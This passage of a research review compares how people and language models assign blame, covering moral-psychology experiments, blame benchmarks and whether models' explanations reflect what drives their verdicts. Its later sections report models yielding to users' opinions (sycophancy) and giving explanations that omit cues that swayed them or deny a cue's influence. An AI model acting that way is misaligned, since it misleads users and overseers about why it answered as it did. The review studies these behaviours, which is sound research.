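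In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people to justify positions they had never taken. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and the researchers then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many gave coherent, unequivocal arguments for the opposite of what they had just said. Those arguments can't have described what led to the original answer, because they supported a different one. However, the survey covered moral opinions, and someone with a firm view about who caused an accident might be harder to fool.

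### Intention as a product of blame

If people can misjudge why they dislike a teacher's accent, they might also misjudge how intention affects their blame. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people a story in which a company's vice-president proposes a new programme to the chairman. It will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead. 82% of people said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Researchers have since looked for this difference, called the side-effect effect, in language models.

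The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, so the gap must come from whether the side effect is good or bad. Someone who says "I blame him because he did it intentionally" may therefore have the order reversed, seeing the harm as intentional partly because they already condemn him. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, a review of when an offender's state of mind affects moral judgment, call this reasoning "backwards inference".

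Alicke's culpable control account explains how that could happen with other reasons. It holds that observers assess three kinds of control a person had over a harm: whether the person acted freely and on purpose, how directly the act led to the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the outcome. Observers can exaggerate any of the three to fit the blame they already assign, a process Alicke calls blame validation. "She must have known the guard was loose" could then result from blaming the supervisor.

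This complicates the tests of faithfulness. A researcher can change whether a vignette says that the supervisor knew about the guard, but can't directly change whether a reader concludes that she was reckless. A justification that cites recklessness cites the reader's own conclusion, which the verdict may have helped produce. A researcher can check for this by changing a detail that has no bearing on how carefully she worked and seeing whether readers rate her as more reckless.

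The evidence that blame comes first is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues point out that this idea can't easily explain why a harmful outcome raises blame and punishment but has little effect on how wrong people think the act was. They also cite Kneer and Machery's finding that observers infer more carelessness when the harm is worse, but also punish severe harm more even when perceived negligence is the same. If blame in the workshop case works similarly, the justification "she was careless" would result partly from the injury and would still leave out some of the injury's influence.

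### Blame that needs grounds

Malle and colleagues, whose Path Model treats blame as the last judgment people make, read Knobe's results differently. They cite studies that found Knobe's pattern in stories with no moral content, which suggests that people were reacting to a broken norm of some kind. In their own experiments, the effect disappeared once they controlled for factors such as what the agent wanted and how difficult the action was. They also object that nobody had measured the early moral judgment that supposedly comes before the judgment of intention.

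They think people normally have access to the judgments that their blame rests on. In court and in ordinary quarrels, people argue about whether somebody caused a harm, meant it or could have prevented it, and they could hardly do so if they couldn't recall those judgments. This is a good argument that people know what they concluded about the supervisor, but weaker evidence that they know how much each conclusion affected their blame. A reader of the job applicant's file might remember the spilled coffee and still misjudge how it affected their rating of her.

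If blame needs warrant, people should revise it when they learn something relevant. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Monroe and Malle (2019) in which Americans with strong party loyalties learned that a violation was accidental or that the offender had a good reason for it. This information reduced blame less when the offender belonged to the opposing political group. People thus revised their blame in response to the kind of information that should matter under the Path Model, but how much they revised it also depended on the offender's party, which hardly anyone would offer as a reason for blame.

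Blame also depends on the agent's character, which a justification based on the Path Model could miss. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues gave 151 people a story in which Jim eats his roommate's ice cream or spoils a television show for him, either clearly by accident or clearly on purpose. Participants rated Jim's blame, then learned that he had a relevant vice, such as dishonesty, or a relevant virtue, and could revise their rating by up to three points either way. On average, learning of the vice raised blame by 1.76 points and learning of the virtue lowered it by 0.52. Judgments of how intentional the act was did not account for the change.

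People may change their answer simply because they are given a new fact and invited to revise it. In a second experiment, however, relevant traits produced a change, while traits unrelated to the offence, such as being unhygienic, produced no detectable change. People do not seem to blame someone more for any bad quality, as a simple version of blame validation might suggest. But Jim's dishonesty still led people to blame him more after the story had settled whether he acted on purpose, so "because he did it on purpose" would be an incomplete explanation.

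### Ratings and reasons from the same people

In the first experiment in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read that a user had told an AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system had decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the system's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. They then explained their reasoning about each, citing intent and foreseeability in 26% of the responses, autonomy in 20%, the violation of a norm in 18% and the system's capabilities in 6%.

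These mention rates show which considerations people found worth writing down. Carro and Lagnado use them to argue that intent, foreseeability and norm violation explain the system's higher ratings better than its closeness to the harm does. But everyone in this experiment read the same story, so it did not measure how changing any of these considerations affects blame, and there is no such effect to compare with the reasons. Participants had also just rated causation, foreseeability and blame. Those questions may have made them think of foreseeability, and some of their reasons may explain a rating other than blame.

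The second experiment did vary the story. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the system's average blame was 47 and the user's was 87. When the system itself chose to hack the banks, the averages were 74 and 50. When it also chose the goal of getting money, they were almost the same, at 73 and 49. More autonomy seems to raise the system's blame only up to a point, but the version with the explicit order also made the user malicious, so the ratings can't show how much his intent and the system's autonomy each contributed. The paper reports counts of people's reasons only for the first experiment. Counts for each version of the second would at least show whether people stopped mentioning autonomy when more of it no longer raised the system's blame.

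### A standard for models

In these experiments, people could explain the difference between acting and failing to act 81% of the time, but the difference between a means and a side effect only 32% of the time. An average score could hide that a model does better than people on one factor and worse on another. A fair comparison would therefore treat each factor separately, with people and models reading the same vignettes and explaining their verdicts under the same conditions.

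A test of models' justifications also needs a comparison like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Models learn from human writing, so they have probably picked up the usual ideas about what justifies blame. A model that writes "because she had a duty to check" may be right because duties usually matter, which is also why an observer would be right. Mayne and colleagues guard against giving a model credit for this by comparing its explanations with ones written by other models.

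Evidence on how well people report what drives their own blame is still incomplete. Nisbett and Bellows measured both what influenced people's judgments and what people said influenced them, but the judgments were impressions of a job applicant. Cushman and colleagues did the same for judgments of permissibility. Murray and colleagues measured what changed blame but didn't compare it with people's stated reasons. Researchers still need to vary the supervisor's duty, knowledge and title, and ask people both to rate her blame and to explain their ratings, to learn whether a model that cites her duty and omits her title is doing worse than people would.

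## Which causes, intentions and obligations move models' ratings

The Path Model identifies facts that a justification of blame might properly cite, such as causes, intentions and obligations. Researchers have varied several of these facts in stories given to language models. The models' judgments usually shift in response, but often more or less than people's do, and occasionally in the opposite direction. Obligation has been tested least. Much of the evidence is about judgments related to blame, such as responsibility, causation, or whether an act was permissible.

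### Agreement with expert labels

The most direct evidence on blame comes from the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which has 7,639 questions. For 4,776 of them, the researchers wrote 472 stories from 11 templates, varying the facts that each template leaves open, and asked about every character. The templates cover eight kinds of event, including a driving test in which a cyclist is injured, a drowning and a shooting on a superior's orders. The other 2,863 come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote these posts as short third-person stories. Every story in the benchmark is available in Chinese and English.

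Characters have a value, usually present or absent, for each of five factors: intention (acting deliberately), voluntariness, foreknowledge, capacity and obligation. A character acts voluntarily if nobody coerced or ordered them, and has foreknowledge if they knew or should have foreseen what would happen.

In the earlier story about an artillery strike on a building with workers inside, the platoon leader and the soldier knew about the workers but the general did not. The model has to say how responsible each man is and how much he should be blamed, which makes six questions in each language. The story's template allows changes to what each man knew and whether he could have prevented the injuries, so in another version the general could know about the workers.

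Two experts in social psychology answered the same questions with "no", "low", "medium" or "high", without seeing the factor values. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers discarded the rest. Each remaining answer therefore rests on the agreement of only two people, and the filter removed many cases on which reasonable people differ.

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models with four prompt styles and averaged the results. They counted exact matches with the experts' labels. For the template stories, they also calculated a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the model ranks a story's characters in the same order as the experts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

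| | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, average of 32 models | 43.10% | 39.82% |
| Exact matches, best model | 56.87% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.03% (Grok-4.3) |
| Rank correlation, average of 32 models | 0.348 | 0.400 |
| Rank correlation, best model | 0.588 (Step-3.7-flash) | 0.702 (Grok-4.3) |

Grok-4.3 agreed most closely with the experts across both kinds of question, with 58.00% exact matches and ρ = 0.627. Based on the label counts in the paper, always giving the most common label in each part of the benchmark would match about 43% of the responsibility labels and 34% of the blame labels. The average model does no better than this baseline on responsibility, but very small models pull the average down. The nine models that the researchers ran through companies' own services averaged 54.50% on responsibility and 52.59% on blame.

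On average, models matched fewer of the experts' blame labels than of their responsibility labels, but ordered the characters better by blame. For example, a model that rates three characters medium, low and no blame when the experts rate them high, medium and low matches none of the labels but has a perfect rank correlation. Models seem to agree with the experts more about which characters deserve the most blame than about how much they deserve.

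None of this shows which factors moved the ratings. An appendix comes closer by splitting the exact matches by whether a factor was present. GPT-5-mini matched 62.82% of the responsibility labels for characters who had acted deliberately and 42.01% for those who had not. It matched 65.78% when the character had foreknowledge and 47.29% when the character did not. Intention made little difference to how often Grok-4.3 matched the blame labels (59.23% when it was present and 61.89% when it was absent). When the character had a duty, GPT-5-mini matched a larger share of the responsibility labels (62.80% against 50.31%) and Grok-4.3 matched a smaller share (55.34% against 61.35%).

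These figures show where a model agrees with the experts, not how far a factor moves its ratings. A model that answered "high" to everything would do well wherever the experts mostly said "high", probably including the deliberate acts, even though intention had no effect on its ratings. Yu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the breakdown as causal effects. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a factor moved a model's ratings in the same direction as people's, let alone by the same amount. We could use the template stories to test this for foreknowledge, which varies in all of them.

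They could not answer it for obligation, which the characters' roles fix. The results for stories about supervisors and parents are still relevant, because these stories are closest to the workshop case. Always answering "high" matched about 60% of the responsibility labels in these stories, more than any of the 32 language models did. GPT-5-mini came closest with 51.88%, while Grok-4.3 matched only 39.25%. Since "high" is the top of the scale, Grok-4.3 must have given a lower rating than the experts in at least about a fifth of these questions. It may give a supervisor's duty too little weight, or it may be too lenient with the interns and children, whom the figures also cover.

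Yu and colleagues also wrote a fixed rule that works out a verdict from the five factors. It matched 46.91% of the blame labels, more than most of the open-source models did. The comparison favours the rule, because the researchers gave it the factor values, while the models had to infer them from the story. Even with these values, the rule missed over half of the labels, so either the experts responded to something besides the five factors, or they combined the factors in a way the rule doesn't capture. A model could therefore identify every factor correctly and still disagree with the experts about blame.

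### Contribution and effort

In most stories, the person who did least to prevent a failure is also the one who could have done more, so it is hard to tell whether a rating depends on what they did or on what they could have done. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, separated the two with a fictional game show. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, the most force they could exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. The lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 10 how much to blame each contestant for a failure or credit them for a success. They compared the models' ratings of 55 such situations with people's ratings from an earlier study. Blame here means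 responsibility for a team's loss, and nobody has done anything immoral.

They then checked which of seven formulas best predicted the ratings. Three use only the contestant's own force, strength or effort. Three are counterfactual, meaning they use the chance that the result would have changed if the contestant, the partner or either of them had made a different effort. The last, called the ensemble, averages the effort formula with the counterfactual formula that considers both contestants.

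In one failed lift, both contestants have a strength of 5 and the box weighs 5. Contestant A uses 20% effort and exerts a force of 1, while contestant B uses 60% and exerts 3. A would have needed a force of 2 to lift the box with B's help, which means an effort of at least 40%. The formula considers every effort above A's actual 20%, in steps of one percentage point, and 61 of those 80 efforts would have been enough. So A had a 0.76 chance of changing the result. B would have needed at least 80% effort, and 21 of the 40 higher efforts would have been enough, a chance of 0.53. The main formulas give these amounts of blame, each on its own scale:

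| Formula for blame | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Force (10 minus force exerted) | 9 | 7 |
| Effort (1 minus effort) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual, both contestants (average of one's own chance and 1 minus the partner's) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble (average of the two rows above) | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Under all of them, A gets more blame, so this lift can't show which one a model's ratings follow. Cases where the contestants' effort or force is equal are more useful. When both had tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the language models put more blame on the weaker one, who had exerted less force. When both had exerted the same force, people blamed the stronger one, who had been holding back, while the models blamed both about equally. So the models' ratings depended mostly on how much force a contestant exerted, while people's depended on what the contestant could have done.

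For failed lifts, GPT-4's ratings also correlated more strongly with the force formula (0.71) than with the ensemble (0.34), while people's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the ensemble. Xiang and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms produced the two sets of ratings. That fairly describes what the ratings depend on, but the force formula leaves about half of the variation in GPT-4's ratings unexplained. It was the best of seven candidates, and one that wasn't tested might fit better.

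*Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, extended the test to ten models, including four from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Force was again the best overall predictor for most of them. Among the exceptions, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to put more blame on the contestant who had exerted more force, with correlations of −0.38 and −0.78 with the force formula. No formula correlated above 0.45 with the blame ratings of Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models in each family generally agreed better with people about failures, but even GPT-4 reached only 0.46.

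So in these older models, exerting less force usually raised blame, as it does for people when the contestants are equally strong. Unused strength, the closest thing here to an ability to prevent the failure, had far too little effect. The models had to answer with only a number, so the results aren't evidence about models that reason before they answer.

### Norms and necessary harms

Nie and colleagues had already found in 2023 that models could respond to the right factors but give them the wrong weights. They used 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral permissibility to compare how much each factor affected models' and people's answers, measured by the difference in average answers described earlier. In one causation story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and it breaks. It wouldn't have broken without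 both children's weight, but people tend to say that Billy caused the damage, because he broke a rule.

| Factor | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| An event was abnormal | "Yes, it was a cause" about 25 points more often | Larger than in people for text-davinci-003; absent in several small models |
| An event broke a rule, and was not merely unusual | More often a cause | Similar for GPT-4 and Claude v1; reversed for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT |
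| The agent used physical force on the victim | Less permissible | Same direction only for ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The harm was a side effect, and not a means | More permissible | No clear effect in any model |
| The act also saved the agent | More permissible | Same direction for Claude v1; reversed for text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

GPT-4's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's for rule-breaking and physical force, but not for self-interest or harm as a means. People in Cushman and colleagues' experiment followed that last distinction but could seldom explain it. None of these models followed it, perhaps because models learn from what people write and people rarely write that principle down, but this is only a guess.

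Size and training had no consistent influence on these effects. For example, text-davinci-003 and Claude v1 were both trained on human ratings of their answers, yet two of the five factors affected their verdicts in opposite directions. For Nie and colleagues' purposes, the reversal on self-interest wasn't necessarily a fault, since people might prefer a model that doesn't treat the agent's gain as an excuse for harm.

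Failure to notice the factors doesn't fully explain why the models differed from people. After seeing a few examples, text-davinci-002 could identify which causal factors a story contained with 85.5% accuracy, and which moral factors with 70.9%. Nie and colleagues also read models' explanations of 80 answers that disagreed with people's. GPT-4's explanations never misstated the story, while those of the small text-curie-001 did so in 8 of its 10 causal cases. They concluded that the larger models had understood the stories but weighed the factors differently. That conclusion assumes that the explanations are a good guide to what the models had taken in. All of these models are now obsolete, so the particular effects are of historical interest, but a model's ability to name a factor still doesn't establish that the factor affects its judgments as much as it affects people's.

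### Responsibility for an illness

Models came much closer to people in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of medical cases. Patients A and B both need a kidney, but there is only one. They are alike except that B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which can damage the kidneys. The model reads that A got the kidney because of B's habit, and that B either quit after the diagnosis or continued. It then rates B's responsibility for the habit, the kidney failure and missing out on the transplant. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without thinking mode, and took the human ratings from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

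| B's responsibility (1 to 5) for | People | Models | Change if B stopped, people | Change if B stopped, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

When B had quit smoking, the models' ratings shifted in the same direction as people's and by nearly as much. The pattern across the three questions also matched: quitting hardly affected B's responsibility for having smoked, but it substantially reduced B's responsibility for losing the kidney. These results are averages over all the models, and some models reduced B's responsibility for the lost kidney much more than people did.

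Causation also affected the models' ratings. In a version about hip replacements, smoking makes recovery from surgery harder but doesn't cause the patient's osteoarthritis. Models held the smoker much less responsible for that disease than for lung cancer or kidney failure, as they should if their ratings depend on causation. The researchers had no human ratings for this comparison, so we can't tell whether people's ratings would differ by a similar amount.

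What B knew changed the models' ratings much more than people's. In another set of stories, B either knew that the habit could damage the kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out and lived among people who didn't know either. People's ratings barely changed across the three versions. The models treated the first two alike but gave B much less responsibility and fault when B had no easy way to find out. They were almost as lenient when a person or an AI system had wrongly told B that the habit was safe, and it made little difference which.

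The Path Model predicts the models' answers, since a patient who couldn't have foreseen the harm had less capacity to prevent it. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models apply a textbook principle of informed choice more consistently than people do. A justification that cites the patient's ignorance could therefore be faithful when it comes from a model but, at least in these stories, unfaithful when it comes from a person. Human ratings are also only one possible standard, and a theory of blame sometimes supports a different one.

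### From responsibility to consequences

Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether the kidney should go to A, to B, or to either one at random. In every version of this question, B had given up the habit and had the same medical prospects as A. Most people (67.6%) chose A. Models with thinking mode chose A 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and the usual answer across all models was to decide at random. Models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit (an average of 5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). The researchers call this the judgment–consequence gap because the models hold the patient responsible but usually don't let that count against the patient.

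Not all models behaved this way. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random, which made it harsher than people. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human answers overall, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of its answers, while people did so in 3.2% of theirs.

A person can consistently hold a smoker responsible for kidney failure and still give the smoker an equal chance of treatment, and many doctors would defend that position. Before answering, models usually wrote reasoning of this kind, conceding that B was responsible and then setting that aside as a matter of fairness. That reasoning is itself a stated reason, so it can't settle what drove the choice. Changing the question gives better evidence. Models still preferred random choice when the researchers asked about the kidney without asking about responsibility, and when they described the random option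 in other words, such as flipping a coin.

However, the models may not have set responsibility aside completely. Those without thinking mode gave A the kidney 37.4% of the time when B had known the risk, but only 12.6% when B could not have known. So the fact that lowered B's responsibility also affected the decision. If one of these models justified a random choice by writing that B's past conduct was irrelevant, that justification would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

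The models also agreed much less than people did that missing the kidney was B's own fault. Fault is closer to blame than responsibility is, so models might assign responsibility more readily than blame. The comparison is imperfect because the question about fault used a longer scale and a story in which B had always reformed. Still, a safety manager can't assume that a model which rates a supervisor as highly responsible would also recommend disciplining her, or that its reasons would match people's.

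### The same rating from different drivers

In the box-lifting studies, GPT-4's ratings of credit had a correlation of 0.90 with people's when the contestants succeeded, but the correlation fell to 0.46 when they failed. Testing only successes would have given the misleading impression that GPT-4 judges teammates much as people do. Successes were a poor test because contestants who try harder usually exert more force as well. GPT-4's ratings of successes fitted the force formula (0.82) and the ensemble (0.79) almost equally well, so those cases could hardly distinguish between the two.

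The same thing can happen with duties and job titles. If the two coincide in 90 of 100 accident stories, a model that blames by title will agree with people who blame by duty in those 90. Only the other 10, where they disagree, can show whether the model responds to title or duty.

In the kidney study, models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average and people rated it at 4.42, but the averages can match even when some models are harsher than people and others more lenient. Both averages are also near the top of the scale, and nearly everyone agrees that an adult who smokes is responsible for smoking. The changes in the ratings when B gives up the habit are much stronger evidence, since a model that ignored B's quitting would give the same ratings.

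A model's ratings can differ from people's even when the same factors drive both. The model might respond to duty, knowledge and intention exactly as people do but answer "medium" where they answer "high". Comparing how much each factor changes the ratings is therefore a better test than checking whether the ratings agree, provided that the stories vary each factor on its own.

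## Influences on blame that explanations leave out

A supervisor's duty and what she knew are good reasons to blame her. A model's rating of her blame may also depend on features that hardly anyone would offer as a reason, such as whether she tells the story herself, whether the injured colleague is a woman, or which answer the user seems to want. Researchers have often measured how much such features change models' verdicts, but they have seldom counted how often the justifications mention them. The most detailed counts come from exam questions rather than judgments of blame.

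### How the narrator tells the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum for judging everyday quarrels. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or nobody was at fault, and explained each verdict in a paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited copies of each post. Some edits should not affect blame, while others add something a reader might reasonably consider.

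| Edit | Adds relevant information? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial details, such as the weather | No | 7.5% |
| First person, without the forum's slang | No | 21.3% |
| Third person ("the main person") | No | 27.3% |
| Narrator admits having done this before | Yes | 12.1% |
| Other people think the narrator was wrong | Perhaps | 11.6% |
| Narrator denies doing anything wrong | Perhaps | 11.0% |
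| The other person has done this before | Yes | 10.6% |
| Narrator feels guilty | Perhaps | 10.5% |
| Other people support the narrator | Perhaps | 9.1% |

When the models judged the same unedited post three times, their verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average, and the trivial edits had no visible effect beyond this variation. Changing the point of view clearly affected verdicts, but some of the changes may be due to the labels in the models' instructions. The original posts came with the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the posts rewritten from another point of view came with labels such as "in the wrong".

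A verdict can respond to added information without being unstable. A narrator who admits to a habit reveals something about their character, and Murray and colleagues found that people's blame also responds to relevant character traits. Overall, these edits changed verdicts barely more often than the models' ordinary inconsistency would, but edits meant to make the narrator look worse changed the verdict from clearing the narrator to blaming them 1,931 times and did the reverse only 601 times. Saying that other people disapproved produced the largest shift, 4.3 percentage points toward blaming the narrator.

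Edits meant to help the narrator often backfired. Adding a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. However, Gemini, which made the edits, also had instructions to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one published example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who shows no remorse may deserve more blame. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the denial and leaving the remorse in place.

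In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the post ended with a denial of wrongdoing instead of his original question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude explained that he was "overstepping boundaries", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive". The quoted reasons cite behavior that was the same in both versions and had earned him no blame in the original, and they don't mention the denial that changed the verdict.

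That is a single example, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how confident the explanations sounded, not how often they mentioned the edits. They conclude that explanations are rationalizations that depend on the verdict. They may be right, but a change in tone is weak evidence for that conclusion.

### The format of the answer

The same researchers also varied how they asked for a verdict, using 1,200 original and edited posts. One format asked for the verdict first and another for the explanation first. A third moved the instructions into the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. Verdicts from any two of these three formats matched 67.6% of the time on average. In a fourth format, the models saw only the post, with no instructions.

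The paper also reports that verdicts matched across all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. This figure appears to include the free-form replies, whose verdicts another model inferred. On a small test sample, that model chose the same verdict out of five categories as two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, respectively, although it agreed with them well on whether the narrator was to blame at all. On 100 unedited posts, verdicts matched across all three structured formats in 64.8% of cases, which is a better estimate of how much the format alone matters.

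Even that estimate probably overstates the problem for ordinary posts. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it had many cases in which GPT-4.1 blamed nobody or everybody. The edits to the story changed those verdicts more than half the time, compared with 8.9% of the time for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdict-first answers but only 9.2% of free-form ones. Some of the gap comes from replies that gave advice without a verdict. Still, someone who tells a model about a quarrel may get a much kinder answer than a researcher who asks for a verdict.

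The format is not a feature of the case, so leaving it out doesn't make a justification unfaithful in the sense used here. Anyone who publishes a model's blame ratings should still report the format, because readers can't infer it from the model's justifications.

### The gender of the people involved

Gender is a feature of the case that few people would accept as a ground for blame. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested its influence on verdicts using 11,270 posts from the same forum. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of a male or female narrator and a male or female other person. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault and gave a one-sentence rationale. The table shows the net percentage-point change in the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator.

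| Model | Narrator becomes a woman | Other person becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −1.6 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | −1.1 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.9 | +2.6 |

The paper's headline figures are larger. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame (the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame) by 2.7 to 9.2. Those figures come from a statistical model that compares versions of the same post, and most posts get the same verdict in every version. GPT-5 mini, which had the 9.2 figure, blamed 14% of male narrators in conflicts with a man and 23% in conflicts with a woman, which multiplied the overall odds by about 1.8.

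The other person's gender mattered more than the narrator's in all four models, even though the question is only about the narrator. Leniency toward female narrators can't be the whole explanation, because then only the narrator's gender would matter, but the result is compatible with a broader tendency to side with women. When Sharma and colleagues asked the models to rate the other person, the models rated women as more reasonable, more sympathetic and less responsible for the conflict than men who had done the same things. The differences were mostly around half a point or less on a ten-point scale.

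Changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic partners. The other person's gender still roughly doubled to quadrupled the odds of blame. All four models showed the effect, though it was smaller than in romantic relationships.

Sharma and colleagues did not count how many rationales give gender as a reason. In one of their examples, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the rent and the debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, and three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama used his concern about money to excuse him in the boyfriend version, calling the refusal "a reasonable decision based on financial concerns", and to blame him in the girlfriend version,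 writing that he had "prioritized your own financial concerns over your girlfriend's educational goals". None of the rationales printed for this example gives gender as the reason, although words like "girlfriend" appear in them.

The researchers could calculate a mention rate from data they already have, since they asked for a rationale with each of about 180,000 verdicts. They would have to count only rationales that treat gender as a reason, not all those that contain a word like "she" or "boyfriend".

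Gender may also affect verdicts indirectly, by making the other person seem more reasonable and the narrator look worse as a result. In most of the models, changes in how reasonable and sympathetic the other person seemed predicted changed verdicts, though the ratings came from separate questions and can't establish a cause. If gender does work this way, a rationale that describes the narrator as "inconsiderate" gives the immediate cause of the verdict but leaves out gender. That rationale could still score well on faithfulness because Matton and colleagues' definition excludes indirect effects, though a man who learned that the model would have cleared him if his partner had been male would probably disagree with the score.

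### A user's opinion and other cues

Researchers can also add a cue, such as someone's opinion about the right answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models' answers in that study systematically followed cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, but their chains of thought never mentioned the cues.

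Models also tend to side with the user, which is called sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) took posts in which people described their own quarrels, and compared models' replies to those people with the same models' independent evaluations of the posts. Claude shifted toward excusing the user least often, but it still excused 27.7% of the users it had blamed independently, and it never shifted toward blaming a user it had independently excused.

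Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how one added sentence from a user affects models' moral verdicts. Eleven recent models judged whether the actions in 240 short stories were wrong or acceptable, which is close to blame but not the same. The user then asked again, after either stating the opposite opinion or questioning the answer without giving an opinion. In a control conversation, the user asked again without the added sentence. When the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 points more often. Claude Opus 5 showed no shift. Mild questioning shifted GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5 by less than 5 points but Claude Haiku 4.5 by 21.7, so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

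The effects were largest on difficult cases. The rate at which Sonnet 5 changed its verdict rose by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its earlier answers had been most divided, and by 17.5 points on stories where it had always given the same answer. An average over many stories therefore understates the effect on difficult cases, which are the ones people are most likely to ask for advice about.

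### Reversing the cue

Testing a model with pressure in only one direction can hide how it responds to pressure in the other. *SWAY* (2026) pushed models toward and away from a stance on Reddit posts. All six models agreed with the stance more when pushed toward it. The effect was strongest in Mistral and weakest in Claude Sonnet.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to choices that didn't involve blame, such as which of two groups to save from death. They posed each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three sets of questions, while repeating the original questions shifted them by 1 to 3. In the rescue choices, 17.7% of the statistically significant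 effects were shifts away from the option the cue favoured.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had done so. In 78% of the trials sampled from significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. This result comes mainly from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few backfires, and it admitted the cue's influence in 92% of those in the rescue choices.

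Some of those denials may have been true, even if a cue clearly shifted the average. Suppose a cue raises the share of answers choosing option A from 50% to 65%. In every 100 answers, 65 now choose A, but as few as 15 of those may be due to the cue, because the model might have chosen A in the other 50 anyway. If the model denies any influence every time, though, some of its denials must be false.

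In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told models what experts or most people had supposedly answered, and varied whether that answer was right or wrong. On factual questions, nine mostly older models gave up wrong answers 40% of the time when the claim was correct, and gave up right answers 32% of the time when it was misleading. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. But before seeing any claim, the models had matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Models that didn't know which answers the benchmark counted as correct would be expected to show similar rates in both directions, so these rates don't by themselves establish Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

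Their analysis of 500 chains of thought is more relevant to faithfulness. A misleading cue had changed the answer in all of them, and in 81.6% of the moral cases the reasoning incorporated the cue as a premise. After reading an invented claim about what most respondents had chosen, one model argued that staying up late to help your boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings". A reader would see an ordinary argument from social norms, with no sign that the claim had influenced it.

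### How often models acknowledge a cue

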